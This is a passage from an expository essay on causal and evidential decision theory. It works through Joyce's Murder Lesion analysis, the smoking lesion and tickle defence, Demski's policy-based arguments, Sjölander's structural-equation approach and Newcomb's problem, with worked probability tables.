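The choice between free and constrained updating can affect which act the agent ends up favouring. In the talk, 30 percent of people had the lesion, 70 percent of them shot, and the penalty for missing was only 10. With those numbers, the agent ends up with a 60 percent chance of shooting under free updating and a 40 percent chance under constrained updating. Joyce assumed constrained updating and said that the agent should end up leaning towards refraining, although either act would then be rational. This partly explains why refraining seems more sensible, but under free updating she would lean towards shooting.

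### Two versions in which she should shoot

Joyce also describes a version in which Mary's preferences are not evidence about the lesion. A chance device in her brain switches into the lesion state 20 percent of the time at the moment of choice. Noticing that she prefers to shoot makes her more likely to shoot but leaves the chance of the lesion at 20 percent. Shooting is still worth 2 however long she reflects, so she becomes certain that she will shoot. Joyce thinks this is the right result, because Mary is in the same position as someone without the lesion whose gun misfires one time in five.

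The comparison with the gun depends on Mary's reasoning having replaced the old pattern of behaviour. If 1,000 people reason as she does, all of them shoot, 800 hit and 200 miss, and the average result is 2. At the old rates of shooting, only 240 would shoot and 160 of them would miss, for an average of −16.7 among those who shot. Those rates can't hold in Joyce's version, because someone who is certain to shoot will shoot with or without the lesion. Shooting is then no longer a sign of the lesion, so it is also ratifiable.

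In another version, Joyce changes the utilities so that shooting is better whether or not Mary has the lesion. A miss now chastens Alfred and makes him slightly less repressive for a day, which is worth 1. A hit is still worth 10 and refraining 0. The expected utility of shooting is 10 − 9 × P(lesion), which is always positive, so Mary can safely act on her initial beliefs without further reflection.

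Joyce thinks Egan's misreading comes from a habit that causal theorists formed while working on Newcomb's problem. Philosophers developed CDT in response to that problem, where taking both boxes is better in every state. The agent's probabilities don't affect the answer there, so causal theorists got used to writing as if her initial probabilities were the ones that mattered. In Joyce's view, an agent following CDT should ignore what her acts indicate about things she can't influence, except where this bears on what her acts would cause.

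Joyce compares this version of Murder Lesion to Newcomb's problem, but EDT recommends shooting here too. Refraining is worth 0 with or without the lesion, while shooting has an evidential value of 10 − 9 × 2/3 = 4. He objects to EDT's use of different probabilities for different acts, but this version doesn't show that method leading to the wrong act.

### What the graph tells her about herself

Whether Mary's preference is evidence about the lesion depends on how the two are connected. Joyce says that the details of her reasoning depend on what she believes about the causal structure of the case, and he describes four possibilities in terms of what screens off what. They can be drawn as graphs of the lesion, her preference between the acts and the act itself:

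| What Mary believes | Graph | Screening off |
|---|---|---|
| The lesion affects her act only through her preference | lesion → preference → act | Preference screens off lesion from act |
| The lesion causes her act directly | preference ← lesion → act | Lesion screens off preference from act |
| Her preference causes her act, which has a non-causal correlation with the lesion | preference → act, with no arrow between act and lesion | Act screens off preference from lesion |
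| The lesion keeps influencing her preferences until she acts | lesion → preference now → later preference → act, and lesion → later preference | Neither lesion nor present preference screens off the other from act |

In each graph, further arrows run from the lesion and the act to the result, because the lesion makes her miss if she shoots.

If the lesion works only through Mary's preference, then once she knows her preference, her act gives her no further evidence about the lesion. So if she assigns a 25 percent chance to having the lesion after reflection, she assigns the same chance whether she supposes that she shoots or that she refrains. Both acts are worth 0 on either supposition, so both are ratifiable. An accurate graph and Full Information have already removed the instability, so adding the ratifiability condition changes nothing.

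Joyce doesn't rely on this structure. When he discusses ratifiability, he assumes that shooting is still at least slight evidence of the lesion when Mary finishes deliberating, because he thinks this is truer to Egan's example.

If the lesion causes the act directly, the chance of shooting stays at 80 percent for people with the lesion and 10 percent for everyone else. Constrained updating assumes this and gives Mary a final 27.5 percent chance of shooting. Her chance of having the lesion is about 73 percent given that she shoots and 7 percent given that she refrains, so neither act is ratifiable.

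In a footnote, Joyce says that this structure is "not really compatible" with Mary being a free agent. His example is the version in which shooting is better in every state. Mary knows that shooting is her best option, so if she is free she should become certain that she will shoot. But if 80 percent of people with the lesion shoot, her chance of shooting can't rise above that, and she would have to think that she was at least 20 percent likely not to do what she knew to be best. This is awkward for Joyce's earlier preference for constrained updating, since his argument for indifference assumes that Mary is free.

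Joyce had already argued for a strong form of this freedom in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007). He held that an agent's beliefs about the acts immediately open to her are closely tied to the causes of those acts, so she can create evidence that outweighs any earlier correlation between her acts and the state of the world.

A non-causal correlation between act and lesion leaves room for that freedom. Mary's preference determines what she does, and the chance of the lesion given each act stays fixed. This is free updating, with its final 9/28 chance of shooting. But it is harder to say where the correlation comes from. Under the causal Markov condition, the graph that would produce this pattern of screening off is

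preference → act → lesion.

The arrow from act to lesion is the same kind of arrow the LessWrong commenter wanted to draw from pressing the button to psychopathy, and it fails the forced-hand test for the same reason. Joyce excludes it by making the correlation non-causal, but he then has to explain why the act is such a good sign of the lesion.

Mary can step from "I will probably shoot" to "I probably have the lesion" only if the causal graph supports it, even if most people who shoot do have the lesion. A hidden common cause of the act and the lesion wouldn't be enough. If Mary's preference had no connection with that cause, learning her preference would raise the probability that she shoots without raising the probability that she has the lesion. She would expect to shoot because she had calculated that it was worthwhile, and that calculation would explain her act without the lesion.

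The remaining possibility is that the lesion keeps influencing Mary's preferences while she deliberates, but she still does whatever she finally thinks best. In that case, her current preference and the lesion both help to predict her act. This fits the story well and lets Mary think of herself as free, but neither set of conditional probabilities has to stay fixed. She still ends up with a 25 percent chance of having the lesion, as long as her preferences remain evidence about it. We can't calculate her final chance of shooting without knowing how strong each influence is.

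None of Joyce's four structures has an arrow from the act to the lesion, so shooting is worth 10 − 40 × P(lesion) on all of them. Mary can't work out P(lesion) from a better graph alone, but she can use one to see whether her preferences are evidence about the lesion, which she needs to know to apply Full Information.

### Choosing an act she will regret

Joyce requires Mary to reflect before she acts, but not to find a ratifiable act. If shooting is still a sign of the lesion when she becomes indifferent, shooting and refraining are both unratifiable. She knows in advance that she will regret whichever she chooses, but Joyce says she may choose either.

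Full Information covers only the evidence that Mary can get before she makes an irrevocable choice, whereas the ratifiability condition also covers the evidence that the choice itself would give her. Joyce thinks it is a mistake to give that evidence extra weight, because Mary can't have it while the choice is still open.

He also thinks that it would be double counting. As with the boat, the expected utility of shooting is already a weighted average of its values on the two suppositions. With free updating, it comes to

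(9/28) × (−16.7) + (19/28) × 7.9 = 0.

This sum already includes the −16.7 that makes shooting unratifiable, weighted by the chance that she will shoot, so Joyce sees no reason to penalise shooting for it again.

Foreseen regret can still be a good reason not to do something. Joyce imagines someone about to eat a bhut jolokia, an extremely hot pepper, when an expert warns him that he will regret it. He learns something about the pepper from the warning, so the expected utility of eating it falls below that of leaving it alone. Mary's foreseen regret has no such effect, because she already knows she would regret either act and still values both at 0 after taking this into account.

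Mary also doubts that her regret would be justified. Regret over shooting would be justified only if she has the lesion, which she thinks is 25 percent likely, and regret over not shooting only if she doesn't, which she thinks is 75 percent likely. A mistaken shot is three times as bad as a missed opportunity, so the risks balance. A defender of ratifiability can reply that Mary will know more after choosing, and that a careful agent should defer to her better-informed self. Joyce answers that Mary has no single later opinion to defer to, because what she will believe depends on which act she chooses.

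If she could take back her decision, she would keep changing her mind until she was indifferent again. Joyce also denies that she should especially prefer a ratifiable coin toss, since at the point of indifference the toss is worth no more than shooting or refraining. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, tentatively prefers Joyce's proposal to one by Frank Arntzenius and David Wallace in which deliberation ends in a mixture of acts.

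Many people will still find it hard to believe that shooting is permissible, especially if almost everyone who shoots has the lesion. Joyce considers a case in which, at the point of indifference, 99.9 percent of people with the lesion shoot and only 0.1 percent of the others do. Of 4,000 people at that point, 1,000 have the lesion, and 999 of them shoot and miss. Only 3 of the 3,000 without the lesion shoot, so the other 2,997 pass up a shot that would have hit.

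Joyce says that the harm risked by shooting exactly offsets the opportunity lost by refraining, and with these numbers it does. In total, the people who shot would have been 29,940 units better off if they had refrained, and the people who refrained would have gained the same amount by shooting. But the loss from the missed shots happens, while the gain that the others passed up does not, and someone who expects shooters to miss may reasonably wonder why the two should count equally. Joyce counts them equally because Mary doesn't yet know which group she belongs to and can't change whether she has the lesion.

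Joyce suspects that the extreme case seems different because people stop thinking of it as a free choice. If the lesion practically settles what Mary does, we can predict her behaviour but have little reason to advise her.

Joyce also distrusts the intuition against shooting in the ordinary case. Refraining keeps things as they are, and psychologists have found that people are often too cautious about risking a loss to make a gain. He describes a version in which Alfred is about to murder ten innocent people. Refraining would let the murders happen, an outcome worth −10. Killing Alfred would prevent them, while a missed shot would lead to the ten deaths and a harsher regime, worth −40. This version subtracts 10 from every utility, so the comparisons stay the same, but Joyce expects some people to feel less comfortable about refraining.

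### Is Full Information an addition to CDT?

Joyce says that Full Information was always part of CDT, because the theory tells agents to act on their best information about what their acts would cause. He has a good case for treating it as a general rule about evidence. A blackjack player should look at her card even if she follows EDT, and nobody would call this a repair to EDT.

In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Armendt (2019) agrees that Egan's cases don't refute CDT but calls Full Information "an adornment". He thinks CDT always endorses whichever act is best given the agent's current beliefs, even while she is still deliberating. Mary should therefore shoot if she acts on her initial beliefs, and refrain if she comes to think she probably has the lesion. If she becomes indifferent, she may do either.

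Armendt also has a different explanation of the intuition against shooting. Someone who imagines Mary deciding to shoot infers that she probably has the lesion and will miss. CDT would then recommend refraining, so Egan is wrong to judge the theory by the advice it gave before her beliefs changed. People who share his intuition stop after one step of the deliberation. At the next step, they would remember that if Mary refrains, she probably doesn't have the lesion.

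Joyce and Armendt disagree about whether Mary may stop deliberating at the beginning. The comparison with blackjack gives Joyce only limited help here. A blackjack player can see before she looks at her card that looking is worthwhile, because she will stand if her total is high and ask for another card if it is low. Mary's initial beliefs give her no such reason to reflect, because by those beliefs shooting now is worth 2, while reflecting until she is indifferent and then tossing a fair coin is worth only 1. So she can't derive Full Information from the rule of maximising expected utility by her present beliefs.

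The player also can't predict whether the card will be good news, whereas Mary can work out in advance that reflection will raise her probability of having the lesion from 20 to 25 percent. If she can already tell that 20 percent is too low, she should correct it before using it. In her case, following Full Information is more like finishing a calculation than gathering new evidence.

Joyce adds in a footnote that a perfectly rational agent would already know the expected utilities of her acts, since they follow from her own beliefs and desires, so she would learn nothing by calculating them. He admits that his account of gradual learning wouldn't apply to her. But such an agent could never have had Mary's opening beliefs, for much the same reason that Schwarz gives in Paul's case. On this interpretation, Full Information adds nothing to the formula of CDT, but Joyce's reply assumes that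 Mary thinks of herself as free and rational. Egan could ask what CDT recommends to someone who has good reason to doubt that she will do what she thinks best.

Joyce's Full Information principle also covers only freely available evidence, and deliberation takes time. If Alfred is about to step away from the window, the principle no longer requires Mary to finish deliberating. Armendt thinks that she can rationally act on the beliefs she has when time runs out, and he expects Joyce to agree. If those beliefs are still close to her initial ones, she should shoot.

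The exact point of indifference can be difficult to find when the probabilities and utilities are less convenient than Mary's. But according to Armendt, an agent who can see that her deliberation would end in a tie can "just pick", without calculating where the tie occurs.

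## The smoking lesion: adding the agent's urges to the graph

In Joyce's account, Mary learns about her lesion by noticing what she is inclined to do. A comment under *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT* proposes adding this kind of evidence to the causal graph as a variable for the urge to smoke. This addition can be accurate, unlike the arrow from the button to psychopathy.

### Harmless and dangerous smoking

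Two different problems are called the "smoking lesion". In Egan's paper, Susan knows that smoking and lung cancer are correlated only because a condition she may have tends to cause both. Smoking itself is harmless, and she would prefer to smoke whether or not she gets cancer. Egan uses this version to argue against EDT. *Smoking Lesion*, an entry on the Alignment Forum (a site for AI alignment research), states the same problem but calls it needlessly confusing and recommends an equivalent one about toxoplasmosis.

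In the dangerous version, which Armstrong's post attributes to Egan, a rare gene makes people smoke but causes cancer only in those who smoke. Ahmed also uses the name for a case against CDT, so readers may need to check which version an author means.

The following numbers are invented. One percent of people carry the gene, and 90 percent of carriers and 10 percent of everyone else smoke. Smoking is worth 1 and cancer −100. In the harmless version, 90 percent of carriers get cancer whatever they do. In the dangerous version, 90 percent of carriers who smoke get it. Nobody else does in either version. Among 10,000 people, the numbers are:

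| | Smoke | Refrain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No gene | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

The chance that Susan has the gene is 8.3 percent given that she smokes and 0.1 percent given that she refrains.

In the harmless version, smoking is worth 1 − 0.083 × 0.9 × 100 ≈ −6.5 under EDT and refraining is worth −0.1, so EDT recommends refraining. CDT uses the overall 1 percent probability of the gene for both acts, which makes smoking worth 0.1 and refraining −0.9. Smoking is better by 1 with or without the gene, so it is also the only ratifiable act.

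In the dangerous version, refraining is worth 0 and CDT values smoking at

U(smoke) = 1 − 0.01 × 0.9 × 100 = 0.1.

CDT narrowly recommends smoking. One commenter in the thread accuses Egan of stating this verdict without doing the arithmetic. The arithmetic matters because smoking is worth 1 − 90g, where g is Susan's probability of having the gene, and this is positive only when g is below 1/90, or about 1.1 percent.

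With the gene at 1 percent, Susan has the same problem as Paul. Smoking is worth −6.5 if she supposes she smokes and about 0.9 if she supposes she refrains, so neither act is ratifiable.

### Putting the urge between gene and choice

Armstrong complains that CDT refuses to treat Susan's possible decision as evidence about her genes. The commenter's answer is that CDT can use the evidence if we add a node for "urges", which the gene influences and which influences what other people decide. The graph then runs

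gene → urge → choice,

with further arrows from gene and choice to cancer.

Suppose that 90 percent of carriers and 10 percent of other people feel the urge, and that until now everyone who felt it has smoked and nobody else has. The table above stays the same. Susan notices that she has the urge. Of the 1,080 people who feel it, 90 have the gene, so before choosing she puts her chance of having it at 8.3 percent. Smoking then has an expected value of −6.5 for her and refraining 0, so under plain CDT she should refrain.

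Refraining is also ratifiable, for the same reason as when Mary's lesion works only through her preference. If Susan supposes that she refrains, her chance of having the lesion is still 8.3 percent and smoking is still worth −6.5.

This works whenever the agent can observe, before she acts, a variable that screens off her choice from the state. In symbols, the requirement is

P(K | A & urge) = P(K | urge)

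for every act A and state K. The expected utility of each option is then the same whichever act she supposes herself to perform, so the act that CDT ranks highest is always ratifiable.

The graph also passes the forced-hand test. If a stranger pushed a lit cigarette between Susan's lips, her urge and her genes would not change, and the graph has no arrow from smoking to either.

Another comment in the thread points out that the same patch would rescue EDT from its own paradox. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the "tickle" of desire that the agent can feel. In the harmless version, a woman who has already noticed her urge gets no more bad news by smoking. EDT then values smoking at −6.5 and refraining at −7.5, and she smokes. The two theories now agree in both versions:

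| | Harmless: smoke | Harmless: refrain | Dangerous: smoke | Dangerous: refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, urge unknown | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| EDT, urge unknown | −6.5 | −0.1 | −6.5 | 0 |
| Either theory, urge felt | −6.5 | −7.5 | −6.5 | 0 |

EDT gets the harmless version right because, once the urge to smoke is known, the choice gives no further evidence about the gene. The commenter who wanted an arrow from the button to psychopathy suggests instead that EDT gets it right if the urge is a perfect indicator of the lesion, but can go wrong if the urge is only a weak sign of it. The table shows that the strength of the sign isn't the relevant difference, since EDT gives the right answer even though only one in twelve people with the urge has the gene.

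Oddly, CDT recommends smoking to people who don't feel the urge, if they too would get 1 unit from it, because their chance of having the gene is 0.1 percent. If everyone followed CDT, people with the urge would refrain and the others would smoke, so smoking would become a sign of not having the gene. Susan's reasoning would still hold, because it depends only on how many carriers feel the urge, which nobody's choice changes.

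A reply in the thread objects that the question was whether we should expect to find paradoxes for CDT, not whether someone could modify it to pass this test. The word "modify" is unfair, because the formula is the same and Susan has only used more evidence. But a critic of CDT can choose an example in which the urge doesn't provide enough evidence.

### A gene that gets past the urge

Two comments describe such examples. In one, a powerful being called Omega examines Susan as an embryo, works out whether she will smoke, and if so gives her a lesion that will probably cause cancer but has no other detectable effect, so she feels no urge that would tell her about the lesion. In the other, the lesion gives her a taste for smoking, weakens her resistance and makes her prone to talking herself into it. Her decision to smoke is therefore further evidence of the lesion, even to an observer who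 already knows her preferences and conscious reasons.

The commenters have the harmless version in mind, where CDT recommends smoking anyway. In the dangerous version, an influence of this kind can bring the instability back. Suppose the people who feel the urge divide up like this, and that nobody else smokes:

| People with the urge | Smoke | Refrain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene | 90 | 1 | 91 |
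| No gene | 990 | 990 | 1,980 |
| Total | 1,080 | 991 | 2,071 |

Half of the non-carriers with the urge resist it, but only one carrier in 91 does. The overall rates of smoking are the same as before. When Susan notices her urge, her chance of having the gene rises to 4.4 percent and smoking is worth about −3, so under CDT she should refrain. But if she supposes that she refrains, she is in a group of 991 people with only one carrier, and smoking looks better by about 0.9. If she supposes that she smokes, smoking is worth −6.5. Neither act is therefore ratifiable. Joyce would presumably have her deliberate until she was indifferent, which on these figures is when she thinks she is about 12 percent likely to smoke.

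A weaker influence would not change this result. If 12 of the 91 carriers resisted instead of one, Susan's chance of having the gene, supposing that she refrained, would be 1.2 percent. That is still above the break-even point of 1.1 percent, so refraining would be ratifiable. She therefore doesn't need perfect screening off, as long as the evidence her choice still gives about the gene is too weak to change which act looks better.

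A defender of the graph can also add more variables. Perhaps Susan can feel her resolve weakening, or notice herself inventing excuses. If so, she can condition on that as well, and the calculation may become stable again. This strategy fails when the gene affects her choice in a way she can't observe in time.

Someone in the forum discussion *The Smoking Lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* argues that if the lesion affects the agent's ability to reason, the question is ill-defined, because she may be unable to carry out some strategies, or able to only with some probability. This is a good reply if the lesion completely determines what she does. It is less convincing if the lesion only makes one decision more likely, since people often have to make decisions while their judgement is clouded.

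### What smoking does to smokers

The epidemiologists' "effect of treatment on the treated", which came up in Paul's case, distinguishes the harmless version from the dangerous one even without an urge variable. Here it is the difference smoking makes to the cancer rate among natural smokers.

In the dangerous version, 81 of the 1,080 natural smokers get cancer if they smoke and none do if we stop them, so smoking raises their risk by 7.5 percentage points. The average effect on the whole population is only 0.9 points, because 90 people in 10,000 would get cancer if everyone smoked. We get CDT's original value of 0.1 for smoking from the average effect, and −6.5 from the effect on natural smokers.

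In the harmless version, 7.5 percent of natural smokers also get cancer if they smoke, but just as many get it if we stop them, because stopping carriers from smoking doesn't protect them. The effect of treatment on the treated is therefore zero. A simple comparison of smokers with non-smokers would miss this almost completely:

| | Harmless version | Dangerous version |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer rate in smokers minus rate in non-smokers | 7.4 points | 7.5 points |
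| Average effect of smoking on everyone | 0 | 0.9 points |
| Effect of smoking on smokers | 0 | 7.5 points |

The comment that introduces this measure in the thread uses it to explain why EDT gets the dangerous version right. EDT doesn't correct for genetic differences between smokers and non-smokers, but here the error happens to cancel out, because non-smokers never get cancer and neither would smokers if we stopped them. The simple comparison therefore gives the correct effect. In the harmless version the error doesn't cancel out, so the comparison gives the wrong effect.

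The comment also warns that the effect on smokers can be hard to estimate. We can observe how many smokers get cancer, but not how many of those same people would have got it if they hadn't smoked. Estimating that number may require untestable assumptions. The invented examples avoid this difficulty by stipulating the number.

Like Paul, Susan may not know which group she belongs to. If everyone who feels the urge naturally smokes, she can tell from the urge that she is a natural smoker. But if half of the non-carriers resist it, she can't tell from the urge alone which group she is in, so the 7.5 points may not apply to her.

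Abram Demski, a researcher on AI alignment, suggests a rule that makes both comparisons anyway, in a comment under his post *Smoking Lesion Steelman*. For a choice between an act a and its alternative ā, he defines

Gain(a) = E(U | a) − E(U | a, do(ā)).

For each act a, the agent supposes that she does a, adjusts her beliefs, and works out how much better off she is than if she had been made to do the alternative. She then picks the act with the larger gain. An act is ratifiable if its gain isn't negative, so the gain measures how far the act is from being ratifiable.

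In the dangerous version, smoking has a gain of −6.5 and refraining about −0.9, so Susan refrains. In the harmless version, smoking has a gain of 1 and refraining −1, so she smokes. Under the same rule, Paul does not press the button (−8.9 against −89 for pressing) and Mary does not shoot (−7.9 against −16.7 for shooting). The rule's verdicts match Egan's in all four cases, including the three in which neither act is ratifiable.

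Demski calls the rule somewhat contrived and says it makes sense only for choices between two acts. Joyce would also object that the rule penalises Mary for foreseen regret that he thinks her expected utilities already include. But the formula needs its second term, because without it the agent would compare E(U | a) with E(U | ā), which is EDT. *Conditional causal decision theory reduces to evidential decision theory* (Mohajeri 2023) makes the related claim in its title about another attempt to put conditional beliefs into CDT.

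### Sjölander's equations

The thread borrows one quantity from epidemiology. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, borrows the whole framework of structural equations, and uses the smoking lesion as his main example. He allows smoking to cause cancer in at least some people, so his model covers both versions. With G for the lesion, A for smoking, Y for cancer and U for utility, it consists of four assignments:

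G := f_G(ε_G)

A := f_A(G, ε_A)

Y := f_Y(G, A, ε_Y)

U := f_U(A, Y, ε_U)

In each line, the causes on the right determine the variable on the left. The functions can take any form, and each error term ε stands for all other influences on that variable. The error terms must be statistically independent, so if smoking and cancer have another common cause, the modeller must include it as a separate variable. We represent an intervention on smoking by deleting the second line and putting the chosen value of A into the others.

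In this framework, an agent is one complete set of values for the error terms. These values determine whether Susan has the lesion, whether she smokes, and what would happen to her if she did otherwise. Probabilities describe how such agents are distributed in the population.

Sjölander thinks that decision theorists often fail to separate an agent's beliefs from the facts, so he adds a variable M for the agent's model of the world and a variable D for the decision theory she follows. An EDT agent chooses the act with the highest E(U | A = a) according to her model, and a CDT agent the act with the highest E(U(a)), the average utility if everyone did a. Both are averages over the population. His alternative, "personal decision theory", tells the agent to maximise her estimate of what would happen to her in particular:

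A := argmax_a E(U(a, ε) | ε; m),

where ε identifies the agent, m is her model, and argmax_a picks out the act that makes the expression largest.

To compare the theories, he imagines a policymaker who can get a whole population to follow theory d, for example through education. The performance of the theory is E(U(d)), the average utility that would result. He proves that personal decision theory does at least as well as any other by this measure, on two assumptions:

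- The followers of each theory have correct models of whatever it tells them to maximise. For personal decision theory, this means knowing exactly what each act would do to them.
- The theory people follow affects their utility only through their acts. This can fail in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor may respond to the theory itself.

Each follower of personal decision theory takes the act that is in fact best for her, so none of them could do better by following another theory. On the same assumptions, CDT does at least as well as any theory under which everyone performs the same act, including EDT.

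We can calculate the measure for the dangerous version, using the original graph in which the urge screens off choice from gene, and assuming that smoking is worth 1 to everybody:

| What people do | Average utility |
|---|---|
| Smoke at the original rates | −0.70 |
| All refrain (EDT) | 0 |
| All smoke (CDT with population averages) | 0.10 |
| Refrain if they feel the urge, and otherwise smoke | 0.80 |
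| Refrain only if smoking would give them cancer (personal decision theory) | 0.99 |

CDT beats EDT even here, in a case meant to show the opposite. If everyone smokes, smoking is no longer a sign of the gene, and the average smoker has only a 1 percent chance of carrying it. Joyce's example of the chance device in Mary's brain had the same feature. But Armstrong asks what one woman should do when most people around her follow their urges, and showing that a policy is good for everyone to follow doesn't answer that question.

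Most of the advantage of personal decision theory comes from the first assumption, under which its followers know whether smoking would give them cancer. Anyone who knew that would choose well. With more realistic knowledge, such as Susan's knowledge of her urge, the theory would presumably give the result in the fourth row. CDT gives the same result if the agent uses everything she knows about herself. Lewis's formula allows this because its probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief. Sjölander suspects that some authors have tacitly understood CDT in this way.

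He also argues that the distinction between causal and evidential utility makes little sense for an individual agent. If Susan's model of herself is correct, she knows what will happen if she smokes, whether she chooses to or someone forces her. That is true, but it excludes the difficult case, in which a woman is unsure about her genes and would learn something about them from her own decision. She still has to decide which beliefs to use.

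### Knowing one's own policy

Sjölander points out that if everyone followed EDT or CDT, their theories and models would determine every choice, so the lesion could affect smoking only by changing someone's theory or model. For the lesion to have a separate influence on smoking, some people must follow neither theory. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski raises a similar point as an objection. The version of the problem in which smoking is harmless assumes that people with the lesion are more likely to smoke. But if they are EDT agents who know the set-up, they don't smoke, so he considers the problem ill-posed.

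His 2017 post tries to repair it with robots that have no insight into their own motives. Half of them love smoking and gain 10 units from it, and the other half lose 1 unit. A hunter has a list of all the smoke-lovers and destroys them whether they smoke or not, so each loses 100 units. Each robot uses its preferences to calculate which act is best, but it doesn't know what those preferences are and can't observe the calculation. The tickle defence is therefore unavailable, because a smoke-lover can find out that it is one only from what it does.

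Demski assumes that the robots occasionally smoke at random. If smoke-lovers following EDT smoked only then, smoking would be no evidence of impending destruction, and they would start doing it for the 10 units. If they smoked freely, smoking would be strong evidence of impending destruction, and they would stop. They end up smoking at one and a half times the random rate. At that point, a robot that smokes is 60 percent likely to be a smoke-lover and one that refrains is about 50 percent likely, so both acts are worth −50 to a smoke-lover. Smoke-lovers following EDT therefore nearly always give up 10 units without making themselves any safer, while those following CDT smoke.

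A commenter shows that the same ignorance can hurt CDT. Suppose that smoke-lovers don't mind being destroyed, and that smoking is worth 10 to them if they are about to be destroyed but −90 if they survive to suffer the after-effects. The other robots hate smoking in any case. A smoke-lover following CDT gives itself an even chance of destruction, values smoking at −40 and refrains. One following EDT smokes, because it reasons that only a smoke-lover would smoke, so if it smokes it will certainly be destroyed and will gain 10. The ratifiability rule doesn't help CDT here, because both acts are ratifiable and the rule then selects the one with the higher value, which is refraining, at 0. Another commenter defends CDT's answer for agents without introspection, and adds that a human could notice a warm feeling at the thought of the act, which corresponds to the urge variable, and infer what kind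 of person she was.

In a later post, *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT* (2017), Demski asks how much self-knowledge an agent needs before the two theories agree. They must agree if she has observed every direct cause of her act, because she then learns nothing new from the act.

Demski's main claim is that she doesn't have to observe the gene, or even an urge, as long as she knows her own policy. A policy here is a probability for each act, such as a 12 percent chance of smoking. He adds it to the graph between the hidden causes and the act:

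gene → policy → act.

He then makes four assumptions. The agent knows her policy when she evaluates her acts. Apart from a small amount of random exploration, her policy includes only acts that her decision theory ranks highest. Every act has at least a tiny probability, so that its expected value under EDT is defined. Nothing except the policy directly causes the act. The policy therefore screens off the act from the gene, so EDT and CDT assign the same values and permit the same policies.

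Demski treats the first assumption as a form of ratifiability, but his agent supposes that she has a certain policy rather than that she performs a certain act. In the harmless version, an EDT agent who knows her policy sees that smoking is better by 1 and smokes, just as CDT recommends. In the dangerous version, smoking is worth 1 − 90g under both theories, where g is now the chance of having the gene given her policy. Both theories leave her with a mixture, much as Joyce leaves Mary, if a policy of refraining would be good enough news about the gene to make smoking attractive and a policy of smoking would be bad enough news to make it unattractive.

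The result also requires the policy to be the only direct cause of the act. If the gene could make Susan's hand reach for a cigarette after she had settled on a policy, the graph would need a second arrow into the act, and smoking would again be evidence about the gene. Imperfect knowledge of the policy matters less. Demski shows that if Susan is only slightly uncertain about her policy, her act can give only a little evidence about the policy's causes, and the difference between the theories shrinks accordingly.

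He describes his proofs as versions of the tickle defence. He says philosophers already know that the two theories agree for agents with ideal introspection, but still distinguish them to cover agents whose introspection fails.

In a note at the top of the post, Demski says he has become much less optimistic about the general argument because of a problem called XOR blackmail. A reliable predictor sends a homeowner a letter demanding money only if either her house has termites or she will pay, but not both. Once the letter has arrived, paying is a sign that the house has no termites, so EDT recommends paying. CDT recommends keeping the money because paying does nothing to remove termites. The letter connects the homeowner's act to the termites even though neither causes the other, and Demski's framework has no way to represent this.

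## Newcomb's problem: which graph is accurate?

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the best known of the many problems that, like XOR blackmail, involve a predictor. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), an agent stands in front of a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes (two-boxing) or only the opaque one (one-boxing). A predictor that has been right 99 percent of the time has put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that she would one-box. The predictor has already left, so the contents won't change.

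Counting each dollar as one unit of utility, the evidential values are

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000.

EDT therefore recommends one-boxing by a wide margin. CDT uses the same probability of the million for both acts. If that probability is q, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, so two-boxing is worth 1,000 more whatever q is.

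### Why Jeffrey wanted ratifiability

The ratifiability test gives these figures:

| | Supposing she takes one box (chance of the million 0.99) | Supposing she takes both (chance of the million 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of one box | 990,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected utility of both boxes | 991,000 | 11,000 |

Taking both boxes is better by 1,000 in each column, so it is the only ratifiable act. The ratifiability rule gives the same answer as CDT here.

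Jeffrey needed the condition because he started from EDT. Skyrms explains that Jeffrey had designed his theory to cover cases in which the states are not independent of the acts, and to do so without causal concepts. He hoped that requiring the chosen act to be ratifiable would rule out one-boxing and let him keep the rest of his system.

Skyrms thinks that ratifiability still depends on causal concepts. To define it precisely, we need a list of states, and drawing up that list takes causal judgement. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction belongs on the list only if the choice doesn't influence it. If the choice did influence the prediction, two-boxing would be worth 11,000 and one-boxing 990,000 whichever act the agent supposed herself to perform, so one-boxing would be the only ratifiable act. We therefore can't use the ratifiability condition to find out which graph is accurate, because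 we need to know which graph is accurate before we can apply the condition.

Skyrms also proves a result about agents who know that they maximise causal expected utility. Suppose such an agent will learn something before she chooses, perhaps just by thinking, and will then take whichever act looks best. Suppose too that she knows which act each possible discovery would lead to. She must then already be certain of choosing an act that is ratifiable now. If she learned only that she will one-box, she would know that she is going to make one of the discoveries that lead to one-boxing. One-boxing would be best given each of those discoveries, so it would also be best given that she makes one of them. The same reasoning applies to any other act she has a chance of choosing.

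In Newcomb's problem, this means she is certain that she will take both boxes. If the predictor is perfect, as in Skyrms's version, she is also certain that the opaque box is empty. EDT then cannot assign a value to one-boxing, because P(K | A) is undefined when A has probability zero. The conflict between the theories disappears, but only because she is already certain that she won't get the million. Skyrms shows that self-knowledge doesn't always reconcile the two theories. In his friendly demon example, EDT and CDT still disagree about the act she rejects, however she deliberates, as long as her beliefs stay coherent and change continuously.

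### An earlier cause of both

The usual graph for Newcomb's problem has the same shape as the one for the harmless smoking lesion. Some earlier state of the agent causes both her choice and the prediction:

choice ← earlier state → prediction,

with further arrows from choice and prediction to the money. Setting the choice removes the arrow from the earlier state and leaves the prediction as it was. The chance of the million is q under either act, and CDT recommends two-boxing.

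Ellery Eells arrived at a graph like this in 1982. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, explains his reasoning. The choice and the prediction are correlated, but neither causes the other, so by Reichenbach's principle they must have a common cause, even if nobody knows what it is. Eells thought this cause could influence the act only through the agent's beliefs, desires and intention. By the tickle defence, even EDT then recommends two-boxing to an agent who knows her own beliefs, desires and intention.

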